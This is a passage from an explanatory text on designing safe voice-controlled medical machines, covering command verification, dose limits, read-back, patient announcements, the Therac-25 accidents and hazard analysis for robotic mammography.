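The expiry of consent matters more for a device that works for months. Under the FDA framework that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, a manufacturer can agree a plan for software changes in advance and then make them without a new application for each. An insulin pump could therefore be running a different algorithm in June from the one its wearer agreed to in January. Asking her about every update would lead her to tap "accept" without reading. It would be reasonable to apply the *Ciarlariello* standard,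 asking for her consent again when an update materially changes the risks or what she has to do, and otherwise just informing her.

Such a record can hold what the patient agreed to, but several things that make consent valid do not fit into its fields. A tick beside "understood" does not establish that the patient understood. The record also cannot show whether she agreed because the queue for the phlebotomist was two hours long, or whether her daughter answered for her. The people who write the record cannot foresee every event she would want to hear about, such as the nurse being called away to another machine. A patient can also lose capacity while every field stays valid. Faintness was the most common adverse event in the Dutch trial, and if a patient starts losing consciousness at 9:06, her record may still list her consent as valid until 9:30.

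## Who may give the machine commands, and how it checks them

A consent record sets out what a machine may do to a patient, but somebody still has to tell the machine to do it, and people increasingly do this by voice. Suppose a woman who wears an insulin pump finds before bed that her glucose is high and tells her phone's assistant, "Give me one point five units." The speech software misses the word "point" and writes "15", which is ten times the dose she wanted and could kill her in her sleep.

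Her command passes through seven stages, and most of them offer a chance to catch the mistake. The phone captures the sound. Software interprets it as a command, then checks whether this speaker may give that command and whether the dose is within set limits. The assistant reads the command back to her so that she can catch a mishearing before the pump acts. The pump then carries out the command, and the system logs it.

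### Capturing and interpreting the words

The software first has to work out when a command begins and ends. *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes VISA, an agent that displays scans and patient data on the surgeon's video during robotic surgery but does not move instruments. It starts recording after it detects the word "davinci" and stops after four seconds of silence. That delay is a small nuisance for someone who wants to see a scan, but it would be far too long for "pause" with a needle in the arm, so the software needs a faster way to handle a stop word.

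Operating rooms are also loud. Shi, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-driven framework for surgical safety check integration using speech recognition*, cite measurements of 53 to 63 decibels for most procedures, with peaks of 95 to 100 when orthopaedic surgeons use saws and drills. They built a system that listens to the team's spoken safety checks and tested it mainly in a simulated operating room. They measured its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. With considerable noise and several people talking, the rate was 18.7% for speech recognition alone and about 13.5% for the full system. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, gives a rate of about 6% for professional human transcribers.

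Voice control can mishear commands even when the vocabulary is tiny. *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation for smart wheelchairs using ROS-based SLAM* reports a word error rate of 6.7% for a wheelchair with only five main commands: forward, backward, left, right and stop. Its 200 test recordings ranged from quiet to noisy. The error rate would probably be higher for people whose illness slurs or weakens their speech, many of whom need wheelchairs.

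The word error rate also gives every word the same weight, so losing "please" counts as much as losing "point". Errors tend to affect words that matter. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical dictation, lists numbers and short common words among the frequent mistakes, and confusion of left and right among the most common in radiology. It also cites an evaluation in which Google and Amazon systems got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time.

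Some speech recognisers transcribe words that nobody spoke. In *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, one version of OpenAI's Whisper invented text in 57 transcripts (28.5%), while none of the other tools did so in more than one transcript. The rate may not apply to commands, which are shorter than clinical records. But VISA uses smaller Whisper models, which could in principle add a phrase to an instruction.

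VISA uses a large language model, the kind of software behind modern chatbots, to correct misheard words in the transcript before anything else happens. The model changes "city" to "CT", for example, and uses the last three commands to work out which picture "zoom in" refers to. Guessing this way suits a display, because the surgeon sees a wrong guess at once and can ask again. The software still sometimes fails. In one of the team's published examples, it mistranscribed a request to reduce the coronal image, corrected the words, and then chose the wrong action.

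Insulin is a harder case because "15" is a valid number, so nothing in the transcript looks wrong. If the model inferred that the woman meant 1.5 and changed the number without telling anyone, the pump would act on a number that no person had checked. When a dose may have been misheard, the system should prompt the speaker to confirm it.

### Who may ask for more

Patient-controlled analgesia, long used in hospitals, shows why it matters who gives a machine commands. A patient recovering from surgery presses a button, and a pump delivers a small dose of an opioid such as morphine. The pump then does not respond to the button for a set time, called the lockout. With a dose of 1 milligram and a lockout of six minutes (illustrative figures), the patient can get at most 10 milligrams an hour.

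The lockout is only part of the protection. Opioids usually make patients drowsy before slowing their breathing dangerously, and a patient too sedated to press the button gets no more of the drug. This limits the dose without any sensor. A relative who presses the button while the patient sleeps, meaning to spare her pain, removes that limit. The pump cannot detect who pressed the button, so it may keep giving her 10 milligrams an hour as her breathing fails, with every dose inside its programmed range.

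Some hospitals authorise a nurse or a trained parent to press the button for a small child. That person must check the child's alertness and breathing before each press, because the child no longer has to be awake to receive a dose. A continuous background infusion also weakens this protection, since it runs whether or not the patient is awake.

Voice control could let an unauthorized person give commands. If the word "more" were enough, a visitor could say it from the bedside chair. Shi and colleagues partly address this risk with speaker verification, which compares each voice with recordings of the staff. Their system had an equal error rate of about 3.1%, so at that setting it would accept about 31 of every 1,000 attempts by the wrong person and reject about 31 of every 1,000 by the right person. The system then applies rules based on the speaker's role and words. For example, if the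 plan is to operate on the left eye, the check passes when the surgeon says "left eye". The system asks for confirmation if a nurse says it, and raises an alert if the surgeon says "right eye".

Recognising the patient's voice would not show that she is alert. A half-asleep patient can mumble "more", perhaps more easily than she can find and press a button, so a spoken request for an opioid needs a separate check that she is alert.

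*A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (Zhou, 2026), by an engineer at the Chinese company Wuhan United Imaging Surgical, describes an assistant for operating-room equipment. Users need a surgeon's level of permission to have it write the surgical report, but anyone can use it to control the devices, including users whose role the system has not identified. Open control is reasonable for a lamp, but Zhou also lists operating tables and electrosurgical units, which cut and seal tissue with electric current, among the equipment that staff need to control. Under these permissions, writing a report would be more tightly restricted than operating equipment that can injure the patient.

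### Why stopping needs less authority than starting

No voice check is perfect, so the designers have to decide what the machine does with a doubtful command. Let *p* be the probability that the command is mistaken, because the software misheard it or the speaker had no right to give it. Obeying does less expected harm than ignoring the command when

p × harm of obeying a mistaken command < (1 − p) × harm of ignoring a genuine one

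For the blood-drawing robot, suppose an unwanted needle is 100 times as bad as a short delay. The robot should then obey "start" only if *p*, the probability that the command is a mistake, is below 1/101, or about 1%. Wrongly obeying "pause" causes only a delay, while wrongly ignoring it causes an unwanted needle, so the robot should pause unless *p* is above about 99%. The ratio of 100 is invented, but even a ratio of 10 gives thresholds of about 9% and 91%.

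"Pause" should not require speaker verification. At Shi and colleagues' error rate, the check would reject about 3% of genuine requests from enrolled speakers. It would also reject nearly every request from a stranger, such as someone in the next chair who notices that the patient has gone grey.

The argument holds only if pausing the machine is fairly harmless, which is not true of every machine. A person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill from lack of insulin if their pump stays suspended for several hours, and nobody should be able to switch off a ventilator from the doorway. With such devices, anyone should be able to raise the alarm, but either fewer people must be able to interrupt treatment or the interruption must be short.

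A workable division of authority might look like this:

| Command | Who may give it | What the system checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, where a pause is safe | Anyone present or watching | Nothing |
| Start | The patient or the operator | Consent, identity, limits |
| More, within the prescribed range | The patient while awake, or a named and trained substitute | Identity, alertness, total dose so far |
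| A change to the prescribed range | The responsible clinician | Identity, then read-back of the new values |

### When patient, carer and clinician disagree

The easiest disagreement to resolve arises when a patient wants more medication than a clinician's limit allows. The pump withholds the dose, and the system tells the patient why and calls the clinician. Repeated requests may mean that the prescription is too low or that something has gone wrong with the wound. The clinician can examine the patient and change the dose range, which a relative or an assistant cannot do.

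A carer may also want to stop when the patient doesn't. If a daughter shouts "stop" during her mother's blood draw because she has seen blood on the sleeve, the robot should pause. Her mother, if she has capacity, then decides whether to go on, because the daughter only has authority to interrupt. If the patient says "stop" and a clinician says "carry on", the robot also pauses, and the law on withdrawing consent governs what happens next.

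At home, a patient and a relative can disagree about a device's settings for months. For example, an 80-year-old man's daughter might be able to adjust his insulin pump from her phone. She lowers his glucose target because she worries about damage to his eyes, and he raises it again because he is afraid of low glucose at night. If the pump obeys the latest command, they can keep undoing each other's changes without discussing them. It would be safer for the pump to return to the last target the clinician approved and alert the patient, his daughter and the clinician to the disagreement. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that manufacturers consider early on who will operate a device, including whether patients can change the target themselves.

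In Zhou's system, the surgeon and the anaesthetist have the same permission level, so rank cannot settle a dispute between them. If the surgeon says "tilt the table" and the anaesthetist, who is holding the breathing tube, says "wait", the table should stay still until they agree.

### Limits on the dose

The woman with the insulin pump is entitled to give herself insulin, so the authority check accepts "15". The next safeguard is a limit on the dose.

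Her glucose is 250 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the American unit, equal to about 13.9 millimoles per litre. Her target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50. One unit from an earlier dose is still active. The correction is

(250 − 120) / 50 − 1 = 2.6 − 1 = 1.6 units

Her request for 1.5 units was therefore sensible. By the same arithmetic, 15 units would lower her glucose by 750 mg/dL, when it was only 250 to begin with. If her clinician has capped any single correction at, say, 5 units, the pump must hold the command and query it without delivering any insulin.

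Holding an out-of-range command is much better than trimming it to the limit. Zhou's software automatically adjusts brightness and level settings to fit their permitted range, so a request for too much light gives the maximum. Treating insulin the same way would reduce a 15-unit command to 5 units. That is still more than three times what she asked for and, by calculation, enough to lower her blood glucose from 250 to zero.

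A cap also misses any wrong dose that falls below it. If the software had transcribed the request as "five", the dose would have passed. The pump should also compare each request with its own calculation and request confirmation when the two differ widely, such as 5 units against 1.6. The calculation must account for what the dose is for, since some people take 15 units with a large meal.

The FDA's non-binding guidance on closed-loop devices recommends that manufacturers consider upper and lower limits on what a device delivers, a limit on how fast delivery changes, and a limit on the total delivered over time. The total should include what the device has delivered "but the body has not yet responded to". Many pumps for patient-controlled analgesia also have an hourly maximum.

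The cumulative limit matters most when two people can give commands. Suppose the woman gets her 1.5 units and falls asleep. Ten minutes later the insulin has hardly begun to work, so her husband sees 250 on his phone and orders another 1.5 units. His dose is well below the cap, but about 2.5 units are already active in her body. The formula therefore gives 2.6 − 2.5 = 0.1 units, and the pump should query the request.

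The pump cannot subtract insulin it has no record of. If the patient injects a dose with a pen, someone has to enter it. The FDA therefore recommends that a device resuming automatic control prompt its user to enter any treatment given by hand while that control was off.

Limits give little protection against a false reading. If the sensor shows 250 when her true glucose is 130, the calculation still gives 1.6 units, and the dose passes every check. Those 1.6 units and the unit already active are enough insulin to lower her glucose by 130.

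### Read-back, execution and the log

Pilots repeat instructions to air traffic control, and nurses repeat a doctor's telephone orders, because the person who gave the order is best placed to notice that it has changed. For the insulin command, the assistant might say, "You asked for fifteen units. The calculated correction is 1.6. How much do you want?" It should read back the exact command the pump would execute, including the unit, and also show it on the screen.

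The question is open-ended because a person who hears "Is that right?" twenty times a day learns to say yes before the sentence ends. A yes-or-no answer also passes through the same speech recogniser that made the first mistake, and "uh-uh" is one of the sounds it handles worst. She should have to give the number again, preferably in another form such as "one and a half", or enter it on the screen. The pump should treat an unclear answer as a refusal. Routine commands, such as dimming a lamp, can go ahead without a read-back, which leaves people more attention for the commands that matter.

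Acting quickly can leave no time to check a command. Zhou's system starts a task as soon as the language model has written a complete instruction, while the model is still producing the rest of its output. Zhou says this cuts the total delay by about 30%. Surgeons would welcome that for lights and video, but with a drug, any question in the rest of the output would come after delivery had begun.

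Even a correct, confirmed command can be repeated, delayed or sent to the wrong machine. If a phone loses its connection and resends a command, an insulin pump might deliver 1.5 units twice, unless each command has its own number and the pump ignores repeats. If the connection returns 40 minutes later, the dose may no longer suit the patient's glucose level, so commands need an expiry time. A nurse watching three blood-drawing robots has to specify which one should start.

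The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log user entries, mode changes, how often clinicians intervene, and anything else an investigator would need to find the cause of a failure. Logs of spoken commands need particular detail, because an entry reading "15 units, confirmed by user" would make the woman seem at fault. A fair record also contains the original sound or at least the first transcript, any change the software made to it, the result of each check, the wording of the read-back, her reply, and the amount the pump delivered. Keeping recordings from a bedroom or an operating room reduces privacy, so somebody has to decide in advance who may listen to them and for how long.

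### A trial of insulin dosing by voice

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a small American trial of a cautious version of this arrangement, which predates the current generation of assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to a voice assistant or usual care for eight weeks. All of them needed to start or adjust basal insulin, the long-acting kind that people inject once a day.

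The clinician set a starting dose, a target range for glucose before breakfast, and rules for changing the dose. Each day, in a conversation of about two minutes, the participant told a voice assistant on an Amazon smart speaker her latest reading and how much insulin she had taken. The assistant applied the clinician's rules and told her the next dose. It was not connected to a pump, so she injected the insulin herself and could decline to do so.

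Participants with the assistant reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days. In the usual-care group, fewer than half had reached it when the trial ended at 56 days. By then, 13 of the 16 people with the assistant had their glucose under control, compared with four of the 16 in usual care. The assistant changed doses an average of 7.3 times per person, compared with 1.6 under usual care, which probably explains most of the difference. Mild episodes of low glucose were about equally common in both groups (11 and 10), and nobody had a severe one.

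The trial, with 32 people over eight weeks, was too small and short to reveal a rare dangerous error. Everyone also knew which group they were in. The researchers measured adherence (83% against 50%) from what participants logged, so some of that gap may reflect better record-keeping by people who were questioned every day by a smart speaker. The trial supports the division of authority well. Clinicians could see the data and change the rules, and did so for four of the 16 participants, in some cases altering the maximum dose.

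People do not always follow a dosing program, even a safe one. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes a test of an insulin calculator that learned from each user's past doses. Users accepted 78.7% of its mealtime recommendations, compared with 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator, and their glucose control was no better.

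The assistant in Nayak and colleagues' trial used fixed rules, so the same answers always led to the same dose. VISA and Zhou's system interpret commands with large language models, which can interpret far more ways of phrasing a request but are less predictable. For insulin, a language model can handle the conversation while fixed rules approved by the clinician calculate and limit the dose.

### From camera commands to SRT-H

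Surgeons have given robots spoken commands since the 1990s. AESOP was a robotic arm that held the camera in keyhole surgery and moved it when the surgeon spoke a command, and HERMES extended voice control to other equipment in the operating room. According to Park and colleagues, such systems shortened operations and reduced the need for a second assistant. The systems used a fixed list of commands, each of which triggered a single action.

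Language has a larger role in SRT-H, the research robot from Johns Hopkins University and its partners that operated on pig gallbladders. Its software has two layers that communicate in words (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SRT-H*). Roughly every three seconds, the upper layer uses the latest camera images to produce a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag. The lower layer receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction if it is off. It then turns that instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

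The researchers trained both layers on recordings of people operating the robot. In some of them, the operators deliberately put the instruments in a bad position, for example by missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover, according to *SRT-H*'s project page.

The team then tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, all outside the animal's body. It had to clip and cut the duct and artery, one part of a gallbladder removal. The task had 17 steps, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, and the robot completed all of them on all eight gallbladders. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. The researchers describe this as operating without human intervention, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools while the robot paused. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an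 expert surgeon.

Eight successes out of eight is an impressive laboratory result, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The tissue also did not bleed or move with breathing. The upper layer predicted the next task correctly 97% of the time, but chose the right correction out of 18 possibilities only 70% of the time. The robot could tolerate such errors because it looked again a few seconds later, which works when a gripper is in the wrong place but would not help after a cut through the wrong duct.

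A person can use the same channel. The Robot Report gives "grab the gallbladder head" as an example of a spoken command that SRT-H can follow, and a surgeon can also correct its movements by voice. This helps with supervision because the surgeon can read what the robot is about to do in ordinary words and answer in the same terms. But software can't check "closer to me" against a limit, as it can with 15 units of insulin, because the phrase gives no distance or force. The limits therefore have to apply to the movement itself. Speech recognisers also confuse "left" and "right", which appear in many of these instructions.

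Spoken corrections can also affect later operations. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) describes a method for general-purpose robots in which a person says "stop" and then tells the robot what to do instead. The system saves the correction, along with the two seconds before it, and uses it to retrain the upper layer. The SRT-H team also wants human interventions to help the robot improve. In a hospital, a surgeon's hurried "further left" for one patient could then change how the robot moves during the next patient's operation. Permission to correct the robot during an operation should not include permission to retrain it, and a hospital or manufacturer should review such changes as it would any other software update.

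## Telling the patient and staff what will happen next

A machine can receive the right command from the right person and still injure a patient because the people around it do not know what it is doing. A well-known example is a radiotherapy accident in Texas in 1986.

### Malfunction 54

The Therac-25, made by the Canadian company AECL, was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with X-rays or an electron beam. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave patients massive overdoses.

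On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after surgery for a tumour on his back. He lay face down, and the operator left the shielded room, closed the door and went to her terminal. She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return to keep the other entries. The screen displayed "verified" and then "beam ready", and she pressed "B" to turn on the beam.

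After a moment the machine shut down. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", the label for a minor fault. The dose display showed that 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested had been delivered. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The machine shut down again with the same message.

The man had felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back. After eight earlier sessions he knew this was wrong, and he was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. He then pounded on the door. Until then the operator could not have known he was in trouble, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

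A doctor suspected only an electric shock and sent the patient home, and staff treated other patients with the machine for the rest of the day. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but according to Leveson and Turner, later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads on a spot about a centimetre across. He died of the overdose five months after the treatment.

The underlying cause was a software error. When an operator corrected an entry quickly, one part of the machine could keep the old settings while another part switched to the new ones. The communication failures were separate, and most would have been dangerous with any fault.

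*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, explains that "verified" meant the values typed at the console matched those the operator had set by hand on the machine. But an operator could easily misread it to mean that the machine was ready to deliver what was on the screen.

She could learn almost nothing from the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine defined it as "dose input 2", and an AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. Those two faults call for opposite responses. The dose display then indicated the wrong fault, probably because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors, which the software did not report.

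Operators could press the "P" key to resume treatment up to five times before the machine required a full reset, and pauses were so frequent that pressing it became a habit. *The Operator Interface* quotes a therapist at another clinic who reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Restarting the machine after these interruptions apparently ended well each time. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

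Information also failed to pass between the manufacturer and the hospital. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said that after the accident he asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether it knew of other overexposures, and its staff told him it did not. Leveson and Turner find this odd, since the company must have known at least about an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April.

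Four days later the same operator made the same slip with another patient and corrected it just as quickly. This time the intercom worked, and the operator heard a loud noise and the man moaning. She rushed in, but the beam had injured him in a fraction of a second, and he died three weeks later. The machine itself has to prevent the first injury, although a working link to the patient can prevent a second, as it might have done in March.

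### What to say before the needle goes in

The first Tyler patient recognised the fault because he knew what a normal treatment felt like. Someone using a blood-drawing robot for the first time has no such experience, so the announcement has to supply it. For the needle step in the imaginary clinic, the AI assistant could say something like this (the times are illustrative):

| Part | Wording | What the patient can do with it |
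|---|---|---|
| Next action | "The robot has found a vein in your left arm. It will put the needle in next." | Object before it happens |
| Sensation | "You'll feel a sharp scratch, then some pressure. Pain shooting down your arm isn't normal." | Tell an ordinary sting from a problem |
| Duration | "The scratch lasts a second or two. The needle stays in for about two minutes." | Notice when something has gone on too long |
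| What to do | "Keep your arm on the rest." | Avoid moving against the needle |
| How to stop | "To stop, say 'stop' or press the red button." | Interrupt without asking permission |

The description of the sensation has to be honest. If the assistant promises the patient that she won't feel a thing, an ordinary scratch may make her jerk her arm. "Some discomfort" is too vague, because it could also describe a needle touching a nerve, and a polite patient may put up with that for two minutes.

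The announcement also has to match what the robot is doing. A language model working from a general description of blood draws could announce the needle while the robot is still scanning, or describe the left arm after the nurse has switched to the right. The robot should trigger each announcement when it reaches that step and supply details such as which arm is being used. It makes sense to fix the wording of these safety messages in advance and use the language model to answer the patient's questions.

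### A warning that startled people

In *Touched by a robot* (2011), Chen, King and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested the seemingly obvious idea that a robot should speak before it touches someone, and got a result they did not expect. Their 2013 paper, *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, gives a fuller analysis.

Fifty-six people took part, one at a time, in a simulated hospital room. Each lay on a bed while a robot called Cody reached over, wiped their forearm with a towel-covered hand and withdrew. The researchers had not told participants that the robot would touch them. The robot moved the same way for everyone and pressed with an average force of about 2.4 newtons, roughly the weight of a 250-gram object. Participants were split into four groups of 14, which differed in what the robot said and when it spoke. It told two groups that it was cleaning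 their arm and said comforting words to the other two. In each pair, it spoke to one group before the touch and to the other afterward.

How people felt about the touch depended on its apparent purpose. Ten of the 28 people in the comfort groups agreed they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning groups.

The warning seemed to make the experience worse. People who heard the robot speak first reported feeling more keyed up (higher arousal), the only difference among 11 measures that remained significant after the researchers' strict correction for testing many things at once. They also reported less positive feeling (25.1 against 30.0 on a scale from 10 to 50) and wished more strongly that the robot had not touched them, though the evidence for both differences was weaker.

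Measurements of skin conductance, which rises with arousal, suggest a reason. Among the 40 people with usable recordings, conductance rose at whatever the robot did first, by about as much when its arm moved as when it spoke. It rose again in every group when the robot touched the participant's arm. The robot's movement therefore gave some warning to the people who got no spoken one, because they watched its arm approach for about seven seconds. Three participants in the warning groups said the voice had startled them, and one called it "thundering". Even so, 15 of the 56 participants suggested that the robot should give some warning, and 11 of those 15 had received no spoken warning.

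The experiment is weak evidence against announcements because its announcements were poor. In the comfort condition, the "warning" was that everything would be all right, the patient was doing well and the doctor would come shortly, with no mention of touching. The cleaning message included the action and its purpose, but not how long it would take or how to stop it. The participants were also nearly all healthy engineering students in their late teens and twenties, and they were touched with a towel, which is much less worrying than a needle.

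The result is more useful for deciding when the assistant should speak. A voice that breaks a long silence just before contact may startle the patient, so the assistant should start talking at a normal volume when the patient sits down. It can give the full announcement while the robot prepares for the needle step, then a short cue just before the needle moves.

The gap after that cue has to be long enough for the patient to act on it. Suppose she needs one second to take in the words and another to say "stop", and the robot needs half a second to recognise the word and halt. The needle must then wait at least 2.5 seconds after the cue ends, and longer for someone who is slow to speak. A one-second gap would give her time to brace herself but not to refuse. If the wait lasts several minutes, she may have forgotten the details, and the assistant should repeat them.

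### Asking the patient to show what she understood

In teach-back, a clinician asks the patient to explain an instruction in her own words or demonstrate it. If she gets it wrong, the clinician explains it differently and asks again. Asking "Do you understand?" is a poor test because almost everyone says yes. Having her repeat the words, as in the read-back of a command, is not enough either, because a patient can repeat "press the red button" without knowing where the button is.

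For the blood draw, the most important thing to check is that the patient knows how to stop the robot. Before it moves, the assistant can say, "Please show me how you would stop the robot." The patient says "stop" or presses the button, and the robot registers the signal. This takes a few seconds and tests both her understanding and the equipment. If the microphone does not pick up her voice, staff find out before the needle is in her arm. A similar test before each session at Tyler would have revealed the broken audio monitor.

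The assistant should check that the patient understands only one or two things that affect safety, because questioning people on every detail would tire them and teach them to give the expected answer. As a second question, it might ask what she would do if pain shot down her arm. A language model can misjudge an answer given in the patient's own words, so the assistant should call the nurse into the room if the answer is unclear. It should also call the nurse after a second failed attempt, since the difficulty may be confusion, poor hearing or language.

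Teach-back should happen before the needle step, when the patient can think and ask questions. Once the needle is in, asking her to explain the instructions back would distract her from keeping still.

### Trust in a robot the patient cannot see

Explanations can make patients feel better about a robot without making the robot safer. *Enhancing Patient Acceptance of Robotic Ultrasound through Conversational Virtual Agent* (Song, Pabst and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for ultrasound scans in which a robot moves the probe over the patient's body. The patient wears a headset that shows a virtual human, which offers reassurance and uses a large language model to answer questions. The robot and the assistant's software exchange messages, so the assistant has up-to-date information about the stage of the scan.

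The virtual human also appears to hold the probe. The researchers tried three kinds of display. In the first, the patient sees the real room, including the robot, with the virtual human added. The second shows the real body part inside a digital copy of the room that leaves out the robot. In the third, everything is virtual, including the patient's own body. The researchers report significant improvements in trust, acceptance and comfort compared with a standard robotic scan.

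Those gains came from conversation and visual effects together, so they do not show how much the explanations contributed. They also rest partly on the false impression that the virtual human guides the probe. A controller protects the patient from excessive force by making the robot arm behave like a spring. If the probe meets an obstacle, the arm moves past it with less force or stops. This protection does not depend on whether the patient trusts the robot.

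Comfort can indirectly improve safety, since a calm patient probably moves less. But trust could harm her if she puts up with pain because a reassuring person seems to be in control. A study could measure both possibilities by recording unexpected movements and how quickly patients report a problem. For an ultrasound scan, reducing anxiety may justify the illusion. With a needle, hiding the robot would also prevent the patient from seeing the arm approach, and that sight seems to have warned people in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

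A kind tone has a similar limit. In *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022) showed 163 people videos of a robot caring for a patient, so the viewers did not feel the touch themselves. An empathetic script made the robot seem warmer but had no significant effect on how viewers rated the quality of care. The purpose of the touch again mattered, with viewers rating the appropriateness of touch for taking a temperature at 7.3 out of 9 and a comforting pat at 4.5.

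The trial of insulin dosing by voice is a better model for testing the instructions an AI assistant gives at home, because it measured doses and glucose levels. Ratings of how helpful the assistant sounded could not have shown whether its instructions worked.

Emergency instructions need an equally practical test. If the patient in the imaginary clinic faints with the needle in her arm, the assistant may have to direct her husband until the nurse arrives. Reviewers could find every sentence in a transcript of its advice correct, even though the husband pulled the needle out first because the advice came as one long paragraph. A useful test would put untrained people in a simulated emergency, with background noise and a frightened person who interrupts, and record what they did, in what order, and how long they took to get help. The assistant's advice must also fit the current state of any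 machine attached to the patient. "Lay her flat" is sensible for most people who faint, but staff may first need to free her arm from the robot.

### Checks before each X-ray

As in radiotherapy, staff cannot support a patient during a breast screening X-ray because of the radiation. Women who cannot hold the required position may therefore miss out on screening. Researchers at the University of York are developing MammoBot, a pair of robot arms that would support these women. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what could go wrong with the system, which was still a prototype at the time.

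They first mapped the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and representatives of a spinal injuries charity. The map has eight main steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient, and led to 19 initial requirements.

The team then applied a method called SHARD, considering at each step what would happen if an action never occurred, occurred when nobody wanted it, came too early, came too late, or used a wrong value. An X-ray exposure is too early if it happens before the patient and the robot arms are still. That could blur the image and require a second dose of radiation, so the team rated it a high hazard. They recommended blocking the exposure until the system has verified that everyone is ready.

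The team used a second method, STPA, to find unsafe actions that can occur even when every component works. They applied it to the people involved and listed 35 such actions, separating the radiographer's from the patient's. For example, the radiographer might approve a position before the patient has settled, or the patient might fail to mention pain. They also listed seven general patterns of error, including misread status indicators and too much trust in automation. Many of the hazards came from bad timing and misunderstanding.

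The analysis led the team to tighten the original requirements and add eight more. Before every exposure and every major change of position, the system must check how the patient is, with confirmation from the radiographer and, where possible, agreement from the patient. The X-ray stays locked until four conditions hold together:

may expose = posture stable AND robot arms still AND patient agrees AND radiographer confirms

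The conditions must be met at the same moment. Suppose the patient says she is ready, the arms settle eight seconds later, and then she shifts her shoulder. Her earlier "yes" no longer counts, because another of the new requirements is to recheck her posture, the planned motion and her readiness after any unexpected movement. The wellbeing check requires her agreement only "where possible", but the X-ray lock always requires it, so the designers will need to provide another signal for patients who cannot speak or press a button.

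The system must indicate its current state, which checks are outstanding and why it is waiting, using more than one kind of cue where appropriate. It must also keep the patient informed and reassured during delays, pauses or signs of discomfort. For the blood-drawing robot, the message could be, "The robot is still looking for a vein. The needle is not moving. This may take another 30 seconds." If the assistant has no information about the cause, it should say so and call the nurse, because telling the patient that everything is fine when nobody has checked would be worse than saying nothing.

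Fault messages must include clear guidance on recovery and block further progress until someone acknowledges or resolves the problem. That would have ruled out a bare "Malfunction 54". Staff could still acknowledge faults out of habit, as they did with the "P" key, but the requirement to repeat the checks after any fault would prevent a keypress alone from turning the beam back on.

Stefanakos and colleagues also require "explicit acknowledgement or confirmation of understanding" for critical instructions to patients. A nod would count as acknowledgement, but teach-back would confirm understanding. This stronger check suits screening because a woman who attends every three years has little chance to get used to the robot.

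The severity ratings are debatable. The researchers class a patient being startled by the unannounced release of the robot arms as an "annoyance", but they rate startled movement during positioning as a high hazard because it could cause a collision. The release may well be gentler, but a woman relying on the arms for support could still lose her balance. The researchers acknowledge that the scale needs more categories for psychological harm. They also state that their results rest on a modelled procedure and expert judgement, so clinical tests are still needed to show whether the requirements prevent injuries.

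### A surgeon with her head in the console

Staff need announcements too, even when a surgeon controls every movement. With a robot such as the da Vinci, the surgeon sits several feet from the patient with her head inside a console. She sees the tissue very well but almost nothing of the room. She can miss, for example, robot arms colliding outside the body, a change in the patient's vital signs, or an assistant leaving to fetch equipment (Clanahan and Awad, 2023, *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?*). The team hears her through speakers that often muffle her voice, so someone at the bedside may hand over the wrong instrument.

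In ordinary operations, staff rely heavily on glances and gestures, but at the console they have to use words instead. A call-out is a message to the whole team about an event, such as "bleeding" or "I'm leaving the room". In closed-loop communication, the person receiving a message repeats it back and the sender confirms it.

Clanahan and Awad's hospital in St Louis uses both in its protocol for severe bleeding during robotic surgery. The surgeon announces the bleeding and tells the bedside assistant which instruments are safe to move, because one of them may be clamping the damaged vessel. Before anyone presses the red emergency stop button to free an instrument by hand, the surgeon or assistant and the circulating nurse confirm that they are ready. They confirm again before moving the robot away. The anaesthetist does not move the operating table until the robot is clear of the patient,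 since moving it earlier could drag the instruments through tissue.

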